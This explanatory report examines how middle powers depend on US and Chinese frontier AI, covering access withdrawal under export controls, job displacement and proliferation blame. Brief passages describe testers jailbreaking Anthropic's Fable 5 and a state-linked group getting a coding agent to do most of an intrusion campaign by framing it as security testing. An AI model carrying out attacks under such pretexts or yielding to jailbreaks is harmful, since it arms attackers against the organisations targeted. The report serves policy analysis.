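# Middle powers and frontier AI: dependence on foreign developers, disrupted work at home, and blame for proliferation

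## What middle powers are, and the three pressures on them

In debates about artificial intelligence, a middle power is a state with significant economic or institutional weight that hosts no developer of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. Nearly all of those systems come from the United States and China, so in practice the term covers countries such as Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and Brazil. These countries have many firms that want to use AI, but they get the best systems from abroad.

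Since early 2025 a small literature, much of it from think tanks, has examined the risks of that position for middle powers. A foreign government can cut off their access to frontier AI. AI can displace workers at home while the profits go abroad. And if a middle power builds, releases or passes on strong AI systems, others may blame it for arming criminals and hostile states.

### Which countries count

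Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some go by military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. In January 2025 Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, loosely defined the group on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, as "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". He named Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. His July 2025 essay, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, added Canada. *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in February 2026, has much the same list but adds Australia and Britain and counts the EU as a single member.

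India fits that definition poorly because it has weight but isn't rich, and Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria fall outside it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models there, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. Kenya and Nigeria qualify because they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile because they are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The sample also includes Israel, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

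Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to published outside estimates. They borrow this test from a 2025 California statute. France and Canada are the close calls, because Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models, but both companies fall below the threshold. One large training run could put either country above it without changing its dependence much, because the threshold is fixed while the frontier keeps moving. Britain is also on the list, although DeepMind started in London, because Google, an American company, bought it in 2014.

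Defining middle powers by position is more useful for thinking about dependence, which follows from where the developers are, not from income per head. Wealth still affects what a country stands to lose. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) combines the two ideas by defining middle powers as countries that have significant institutional and industrial capacity but cannot develop frontier AI. Because of that capacity, they "have something to transform", unlike the poorest countries.

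### The terms

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Training is the computation that produces those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing software. Both need compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Every use of a model requires inference, so a country that uses AI but trains no models still needs compute, either its own or someone else's.

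A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access as a service, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers gave access to 45 of them through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's machines. This was the most common form of access, followed by unrestricted open weights.

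A foreign provider can end a middle power's access to a closed model at any time, but the country can keep using an open model it has downloaded. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls for countries to have their own AI strategies, but still rates reliance on foreign open models as significantly better than reliance on foreign closed ones. It does not call that independence. The foreign developer still decides whether to make a next version and whether to release its weights.

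An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before supplying a good, technology or service to foreigners. Proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors, including criminals and hostile states. Governments use export controls partly to slow proliferation, which is one reason access to AI is hard to separate from fears about its spread.

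### How concentrated frontier AI is

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, as of 27 October 2026, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI's older *AI supercomputers performance share by country* measures the performance of large chip clusters instead. It put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15% in May 2025, and describes the role of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

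Counting compute by location slightly overstates the middle powers' share, since a data centre in Europe or Asia may belong to an American company. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Other countries have an even smaller share of the compute used for training. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch's model database up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. The big exception is manufacturing, where one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

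Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and France, Canada and Britain with one each. The South Korean science ministry, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), has since put the count at 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea. These are hand-picked lists of noteworthy models, so they are a poor guide to which country is ahead, and rankings are a better one.

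Two recent rankings of AI models show no middle-power developer at the top. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, Anthropic led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, according to Stanford HAI. Three other American companies came next, xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481), followed by two Chinese ones, Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). The points work like chess ratings, and the 79-point gap between first and sixth means that voters would prefer the leader's answer only about 61% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, a more recent ranking on professional work tasks, had models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer of Kimi in the first three places in autumn 2026, with 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856 points. The margins of error are around 26 points, so these three models are tied.

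The widest gap is in money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, by Stanford HAI's count. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, as Brookings points out, so the true ratio is surely less than 23 to 1. Among the middle powers, Britain attracted $4.5 billion in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion for the United States, according to Chatham House. American investment then rose to more than two and a half times its 2024 level in 2025.

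### Three pressures

**Revocable access.** A company in Lyon that builds its customer service on a closed American model pays for access by the request. The provider can cut off that access, and the US government can order it to do so. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), Leicht sees three motives for cutting off access: preventing distillation (training a rival model on a stronger model's answers), preventing misuse, and giving American buyers priority for scarce computing capacity. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. Middle powers most fear that Americans will keep a model while their allies lose it, and this case is weaker evidence for that because Americans lost access too. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos that April is closer to what they fear. According to Leicht, the first list of approved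 users contained no firm or government outside the United States, and by late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start.

**Labour disruption without matching revenue.** Suppose a Korean insurer replaces half its claims handlers with a subscription to an American model. Korea loses the income tax and social contributions on their wages, and the subscription fee becomes revenue in California. A country can feel the effect even if its own firms don't adopt AI, because its exporters face rivals who use it to produce more cheaply. Leicht argues that the usual remedy, taxing the winners to help the losers, works best where the winners are, and the tax base that grows with AI revenue is American. Some of the gain does stay in Korea, since the insurer would only buy the subscription if it saved more than the fee, and Korea can tax the higher profit. How serious the problem is therefore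 depends on how much AI companies can charge and how many jobs are lost. Leicht calls the economics of labour replacement far from settled.

The third pressure is **blame for proliferation**. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. A government that funded the model, or merely allowed its release, may then have to answer for what others do with it. A country can also be blamed for goods that pass through it. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considered the mismatch consistent with large-scale chip smuggling, which puts Malaysia under suspicion as the transit country. Even a customer may come under suspicion. Tom Reed, interviewing Leicht for 80,000 Hours in July 2026, cited a Wired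 report that the June directive came partly because Anthropic had given Mythos access to SK Telecom, a South Korean operator that US officials accused of ties to China. This allegation is third-hand, and the case for this pressure still rests more on predictions than on past events.

### Why the pressures form a bind

If France, tired of depending on American goodwill, paid for a strong model about four months behind the frontier and published the weights, French hospitals and firms could run it on their own machines. No foreign government could take it away, but everyone else could run it too.

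Reed put a version of this plan to Leicht in the same interview, and suggested telling Washington that the best open model in the world would no longer be Chinese. Leicht doubted that this would persuade Americans. They would have four months to prepare defences against any dangerous capability their companies developed before "every terrorist, every non-state actor, every rogue nation" had it as well. American developers would also have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. Washington could retaliate. Brookings expects that even a careful joint effort by middle powers could meet threats of licence conditions on advanced chips, which France would need for its next model. So trying to escape dependence on foreign developers invites blame for proliferation, which can lead to renewed dependence. The French model can also displace the same office workers as an American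 one, though less of the money leaves the country.

The charge of proliferation is considerably weaker if the model is no better than the near-frontier Chinese open-weight models already available at very low cost, because a French model of that quality would give a terrorist almost nothing new. But France would also have less reason to build it, since it could download a Chinese model instead, unless it distrusts the source or expects Chinese companies to stop publishing. Leicht thinks they may be starting to do so. The dilemma is hardest for a country whose open model is better than anything already public.

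### How far people agree

Leicht has done the most to frame the problem this way, though his account has changed. In January 2025 he worried that middle powers would miss out on growth, that their share of the benefits would depend on compute and foreign policy, and that their safety would depend on foreign defensive systems. He mentioned open models only as a lifeline that he thought was risky to count on. By July 2026, when he told 80,000 Hours that countries without frontier models would by default take on all of the risk and as little as possible of the benefit, the argument also included the objection that open models would arm terrorists. Politicians were by then making related points. At Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together so that hegemons could not crush them.

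Sources disagree about how large these pressures are. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an alarmed post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a future in which the United States produces 99% of world output. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (February 2026) holds that a model near the frontier is good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from manufacturing to health care and shipping, if people use it at scale. If so, losing the best model for a few months would do little harm, and most of the pressure on middle powers would ease.

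Leicht grants that it "remains to be seen" how much the frontier matters. He leans towards thinking it matters a great deal, partly because the companies just behind the leaders are falling further behind in chips, and partly because some uses involve competing against an opponent who may have a better model. A hospital can still schedule its operating theatres with last year's model, but a bank that relies on last year's model to defend itself against an attacker using this year's may lose money.

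## How access to foreign frontier AI is granted and withdrawn

A foreign government may decide whether that bank gets this year's model. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponised interdependence". Global networks such as financial messaging and the internet run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off or monitor the traffic. Farrell and Newman call these the "chokepoint effect" and the "panopticon effect".

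Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that frontier AI fits this template, except that the hub is a handful of products and their cloud infrastructure. Suppose a bank in Copenhagen uses a closed American model to check its software for flaws. The weights stay on the provider's machines, so the bank has nothing that would keep working if the provider cut off access. An imported machine tool can run for years after the supplier ends deliveries. Moving the data centre to Denmark wouldn't help much if an American company still ran it. As Bilal Baloch writes for the Atlantic Council, whoever has legal authority over the company has authority over its model, wherever the model runs.

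The bank's requests also contain its code, which exposes the bank to the panopticon effect. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company did this to study and block jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. That purpose is sensible, but a company's home government may demand any record the company keeps.

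### From chips to a running service

American export controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and it later extended them to countries that it thought might pass the goods on. Chips suit this kind of law because they are physical objects that cross a border, and the seller can apply for a licence before shipping them.

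The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under an arms embargo faced near-total restriction, and everyone else faced a cap on how much computing power they could import. The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time, but only those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Allies in the middle tier objected. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, and it put nothing in its place. The framework had at least let governments look up their tier and argue about it. The statute behind it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, stayed in force.

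*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that the government might try to control: a model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model by a foreigner. The weights fit existing law most easily, but they stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them reaches only the developer's foreign employees and would not have stopped the Danish bank from using a model over the internet. Dangerous outputs, such as working code for a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled technology too. The legal basis for controlling foreigners' use of the running model was the weakest. The Commerce Department had written in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives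 passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The Commerce Department claimed that power in June 2026 without waiting for the bill. It used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Commerce had sent them fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but it had never used one against all foreigners. One of the two legal grounds in the letter was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. The regulations tie that ground to particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for extending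 it to every other country. An American customer with employees in Canada soon sued to have the order struck down.

### The Mythos and Fable episode

Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group, under the name Project Glasswing, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general sale. The group consisted of 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Within weeks the White House blocked Anthropic's proposal to enlarge the group from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of compute, as Siddharth Yadav writes for ORF Middle East.

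Foreign financial authorities were alarmed. Germany's Bundesbank publicly asked for European access. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called an emergency meeting with the central bank on 23 April. In Singapore, minister of state Tan Kiat How told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume early access to future models. The Swiss regulator FINMA instead worried that uncontrolled availability of such models would be a systemic risk.

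A few governments gained access. Britain's AI Security Institute received Anthropic's Mythos early enough to publish an evaluation in April, and OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its cyber model, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Around the start of June, Anthropic announced it would extend Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that any relief lasted less than two weeks.

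By then Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to make it safe for everyone. Fable 5 had been on sale for a few days when the government acted. Besides the suspicions about SK Telecom, the reported trigger was a warning from Amazon, an Anthropic investor and compute supplier, that testers had got past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

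The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks compared what it unlocked to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, that it had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later came to see the document that had raised the alarm as misleading. This supports Anthropic's account, though the evidence is second-hand.

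On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had cleared some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, gave it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

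The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and users around the world got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Free Press Journal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the period ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The government later also dropped the limits on GPT-5.6.

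### What has replaced the directive

The United States has not yet published a rule setting out which models a foreign government's people may use, or when. On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give federal agencies up to 30 days to examine a model before release. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as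 de facto licensing. At that point, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Early access matters a great deal to countries like Britain, whose AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. Foreign companies that only want a subscription have less to fear for now. On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale while keeping Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The 2025 framework sorted countries into tiers, but the system that has emerged looks more like tiers of products, with the strongest model going to a list of users that Washington has a say in.

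Washington adopted a standing rule on chips in November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for certain advanced computing items bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the diffusion framework, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. The rule does not determine who may use Claude or ChatGPT. The Commerce Department used to advise that export law did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Now a Malaysian company that bought its chips legally may need American permission to take on a large Chinese customer. American control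 therefore continues after the chips are sold, which matters to any middle power that hopes to gain independence by owning data centres.

### What defenders lose

The most serious argument for guaranteed access is cyber defence. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly thirty companies and government bodies, and few of the intrusions succeeded. They got Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work by presenting it as legitimate security testing. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, with a full attempt costing about £65.

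The same skill helps defenders, who can look for flaws first. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers knew about the flaw at the time, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Mythos worked on a much larger scale, and by June 2026 it had surfaced 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

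An export order mainly restricts people who obey it. A hospital in Lille would lose the model on the day the order arrived, while a criminal could use a stolen American account or an open-weight model. In tests, open-weight models trail the closed frontier on cyberattacks by a narrowing margin. Christakis adds that the June order restricted people by nationality rather than by threat, so it covered a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American cybercriminal. If attackers' tools keep improving while defenders' tools depend on a licence, a country's defences can fall behind through no fault of its own.

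Still, the damage from a short interruption is easy to exaggerate. Woodward and Rogoyski, who argue for access, concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that organisations already struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Countries without Mythos also benefit when others use it, because if an American company finds a hole in a web browser, Danish users get the patch too. A long exclusion would hurt the security of software that only Denmark uses, such as its tax system or its banks' own code, because nobody abroad will check it.

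Restricting access also stops some attackers. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Anthropic's own service, and tighter customer checks could have kept it out. A middle power therefore has good reason to want its own defenders on the list, but little to gain from abolishing it.

### Withdrawal in wartime

Military users have already lost access to commercial services during wars, and *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples from the satellite industry. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their Starlink connection on their way to attack Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, had decided not to activate the service in that area. In 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the American company Planet Labs announced that, at the White House's request, it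 would indefinitely withhold its images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone and release them only case by case.

Musk made a private decision and Planet Labs agreed to a request, without an export order in either case. A middle power that studies only American export law will miss some of the ways it can lose a service. Contracts may not protect it much either. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could sue, and one American court granted it a preliminary injunction, but Gupta argues that a foreign defence ministry would have no such standing.

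She also warns of a "soft kill switch". A provider could slow a model's responses, quietly make it less accurate or swap in an older version, and a foreign army might not be able to prove it. She doesn't claim that any provider has done this. Defence ministries still have good reason to keep testing the models they rely on, because a slight loss of accuracy is harder to notice than an outage. The satellite cases are weaker evidence about ordinary commercial access, because both arose in active war zones, where a supplier has unusual reasons to limit service.

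### Kill switch or red herring

The French MP Philippe Latombe called the June directive a clear case of a kill switch, and presidential hopefuls from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left treated it as proof of dependence on foreign AI. Leicht, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, called the affair a "red herring" because Americans had lost access to Fable too.

Leicht argues that if the US government lets every American firm use a model without vetting, the model can't be very dangerous, so there is no strong security reason to keep it from Britain or Japan. If the model is dangerous, most Americans won't get it either. The risk to insure against is therefore the economic one, that American firms will have a model their foreign competitors can't buy. He thinks a country could reasonably negotiate for equal access to commercial models, but that getting its firms into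 something like Project Glasswing would depend mostly on meeting American security standards, including on ties to China.

Christakis also rejects the kill-switch reading, on legal grounds. According to press accounts, the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, it needed a legal tool it could use the same day and had few options. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a largely foreign threat. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than stop. No agency can recall software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. That left export control, which by its nature applies to foreigners. On this view, the order's wording came from the statute and wasn't aimed at Europe.

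This is persuasive about what the government wanted in June 2026, but less reassuring about what would happen next time. Americans lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was American. A provider that checks its customers' identities could obey the same letter by cutting off only foreigners, and providers are moving towards such checks because of security worries. Something similar happened on a small scale when exemptions let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June to the end of the month, while organisations in allied countries couldn't. That lasted only a few days and involved a model that few people could use anyway, but it was the kind of unequal access that Leicht says the Fable shutdown was not.

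The directive proves that Washington can withdraw a frontier model from the whole world within hours and without consulting allies, but not that it wants to keep such models for Americans. The White House's refusal to let Project Glasswing grow is better evidence of that. Its motive is still unclear, because a shortage of compute could also explain the refusal and would have been a reason to turn away American applicants too.

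### What restrains Washington

American developers need foreign customers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes two harms from excessive controls: the companies lose revenue that they need to build their next products, and buyers turn to alternatives that may be worse but are available. Woodward and Rogoyski think the leading developers are financially fragile, with borrowing that far exceeds their earnings, which would make a long ban more damaging. Rozenshtein noted in the first days of the ban that the government also had a reason to settle quickly, since a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted Fable back on sale as soon as possible. Commercial pressure could explain why the ban was reversed so quickly, but so could the simpler explanation that Anthropic fixed the problem.

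Buyers have alternatives to American models. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4, an open-weight model that American government evaluators placed about eight months behind the American frontier. Its price was roughly a seventh of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On OpenRouter, a service that offers programmers a choice of many models, Chinese models handled over 45% of weekly traffic that month, up from less than 2% in October 2024. Those figures predate the ban, so price must explain most of the shift. They also measure text processed rather than money spent, and cover only one platform, which attracts cost-conscious programmers. CEPA, a think tank, says that European and Asian customers have begun to look for less erratic suppliers since the ban, and it expects the damage to American reliability to be hard to undo.

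GPS is an older example of a technology that its provider could withdraw from other countries. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the mere possibility of denial leads even allies to duplicate a technology. But a satellite system stays useful for many years after launch, while a country that duplicated today's best AI model would have to do it again next year. A threat to build an alternative is therefore less credible for AI than it was for navigation.

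Commercial pressure also protects foreign access to some products more than others. Fable 5 was on general sale, so Anthropic lost money at home and abroad every day it was unavailable. Mythos 5 went to a short list of users and must have brought in much less. A developer would lobby hard to restore foreign access to a model like Fable 5, especially if it had promised that access in return for data centres abroad. It would gain far less by fighting for one like Mythos 5, the kind central banks and security agencies most want.

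### Beijing's version of the same power

Switching to Chinese models would leave a middle power dependent on a different foreign government. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register their models with the state before releasing them to the public. According to Compliance Week, small additions to these rules would let Beijing control who receives a model abroad. China's National Intelligence Law also requires companies to cooperate with the security services. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, even though Manus had moved from Beijing to Singapore.

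The big difference is that the leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights. A bank that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers avoids both of the effects that Farrell and Newman describe, because nobody in China can switch the model off or read the bank's requests. Both remain possible if the bank uses the model through a Chinese company's servers. Beijing can always prevent the release of the next version, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts think it might, for instance if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. The bank would then be defending itself with a model that fell further behind each month.

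## How AI built abroad affects jobs at home

A country that keeps its access to the best foreign models can still lose jobs to them. Companies at home may buy foreign AI instead of employing people. Even if no one in the country adopts AI, clients abroad may use it for work they used to outsource there, and competitors abroad may use it to take customers from local firms.

### The three channels

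AI built abroad can replace workers at home, as when a Korean insurer replaces claims handlers with a subscription to an American AI service. In practice, replacement may begin with parts of jobs. Cho (2026), in *71% of Korean firms see AI replacing part of work*, reports that about seven in ten South Korean companies have seen AI take over roughly a tenth of their tasks, though experts there had not yet seen a sharp fall in jobs. If AI does a tenth of everyone's work in an office of ten, there is no obvious person to dismiss, but the manager may not replace the next one who leaves. Economists therefore look for early effects in hiring, especially of young people.

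Outsourcing exposes a different group of countries. Indian IT companies maintain software for foreign businesses, and Philippine call centres answer those businesses' phones. If an American airline replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI system, people there lose their jobs even if no Philippine company has bought any AI. Leicht's *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World* suggests that Americans might welcome this as a kind of reshoring, in which office work comes back from abroad but AI does it. An Indian company could keep its client by running the AI itself, but it would probably need fewer programmers.

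Nobody can say with much confidence how much outsourced work has been lost to AI, because the most detailed employment studies come from the rich countries that buy this work. If a Danish bank cancels a contract in Bangalore, Danish records will show at most a saving for the bank, not any jobs lost in India.

Foreign competition can hurt firms that never outsourced or automated anything. Suppose a translation agency in Lisbon loses its clients to an American service that uses AI to charge a fifth of the price. Leicht expects this kind of pressure on local services as well as on exporters. The agency might survive by adopting AI too, but with fewer translators. A government that promotes AI to keep its firms competitive may therefore speed up the replacement of workers in those firms. The policy may still be right, because it can save some jobs that would be lost if the firms closed.

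### Why disruption might reach other countries first

Leicht thinks the damage will probably come earlier and be worse outside the United States. One of his reasons is that people who already work with AI are harder to replace with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision.

In a hypothetical example, a German insurer handles 1,000 claims a month. A clerk without AI costs €4,000 a month and handles 100 claims, or €40 per claim. A clerk who uses AI well costs €4,100 a month, including the subscription, and handles 160 claims, or about €26 per claim. An AI agent would process claims for €15 each but cost €300,000 to set up. If the agent replaced clerks who don't use AI, the insurer would recover the setup cost in a year. If it replaced clerks who use AI well, that would take more than two years, and the insurer may decide to keep the clerks.

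But six or seven clerks who use AI can do the work of ten. Leicht admits that his account is simplified and that more productive workers reduce the need for new hires. He relies on growth to make up for this, because a growing economy creates new companies, which must choose between hiring ten people who use AI and paying for ten agents. The insurer in the example would need about 60% more claims to keep all ten clerks.

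The set-up cost may also differ between companies. A company whose staff already use AI has probably organised its records, trained its managers and learned where the models fail. If that experience cut the cost of introducing agents to €100,000, the insurer with AI-using clerks would recover the money in under ten months, sooner than the insurer without them. Using AI therefore protects workers only if it raises their output more than it lowers the cost of replacing them. Leicht assumes that it does but offers no measurements.

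His other reason is the location of new jobs. Even if agents displace existing workers, entrepreneurs will find new uses for the agents and hire people, at least for a time. Leicht expects many of those businesses to start in the United States, because it has a strong record with technology start-ups and founders from elsewhere want to move there. Displaced workers in other countries, such as a claims handler in Cologne, can't easily take those jobs.

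Leicht considers the objection that America has more office workers and so more to lose. He replies that its share of such workers isn't much larger than in many other big economies, and that they tend to be more skilled, which may make them easier to assist than to replace. But he doesn't think anyone knows enough about individual sectors to rank countries by their mix of jobs. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* he also allows that the American and Chinese labour markets might suffer more at first, at least compared with those of countries that shut out frontier AI, though he expects that choice to harm those countries later.

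### Which countries use AI most

The United States is well behind several middle powers on the best-known international measure of AI adoption, Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use generative AI (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). Leicht thought America would probably lead, because its people get the technology by default, know a lot about it and have a government that encourages them to use it. The table gives Microsoft's estimates for some of the leading countries and the United States, with most of the later figures as reported by Digital Today (2026).

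| Country | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Norway | 46.4% | 48.6% |
| Ireland | 44.6% | 48.4% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% |

The United States rose from 24th place to 21st between the two periods. In late 2025 Britain, Australia and Canada were also well ahead of it, while Germany, Denmark and Taiwan were within half a percentage point. Japan, India and Brazil were outside the top 25. If broad use of AI protects workers, then Norwegian and French workers should be safer than American ones, and Leicht's warning fits Japan or Brazil better.

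These figures measure how many people use AI, but his argument depends on how well they use it at work. A student who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who supervises agents all day. Microsoft bases its estimates partly on activity from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for the devices it can't see, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

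In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried one at work but only 28% used one daily (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*). Surveys of companies also vary widely. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps*, cite one estimate that 30% of Norwegian firms used AI in 2025 and another that 55% did. Americans may use AI more intensively than the share of users suggests, but the claim that America leads on adoption in general no longer looks safe.

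Adoption figures also don't test Leicht's argument about new firms, and America's huge lead in private AI investment gives that argument stronger support. But investment is only a rough guide to where new jobs will appear, since a business that uses AI to offer legal advice can succeed without much capital.

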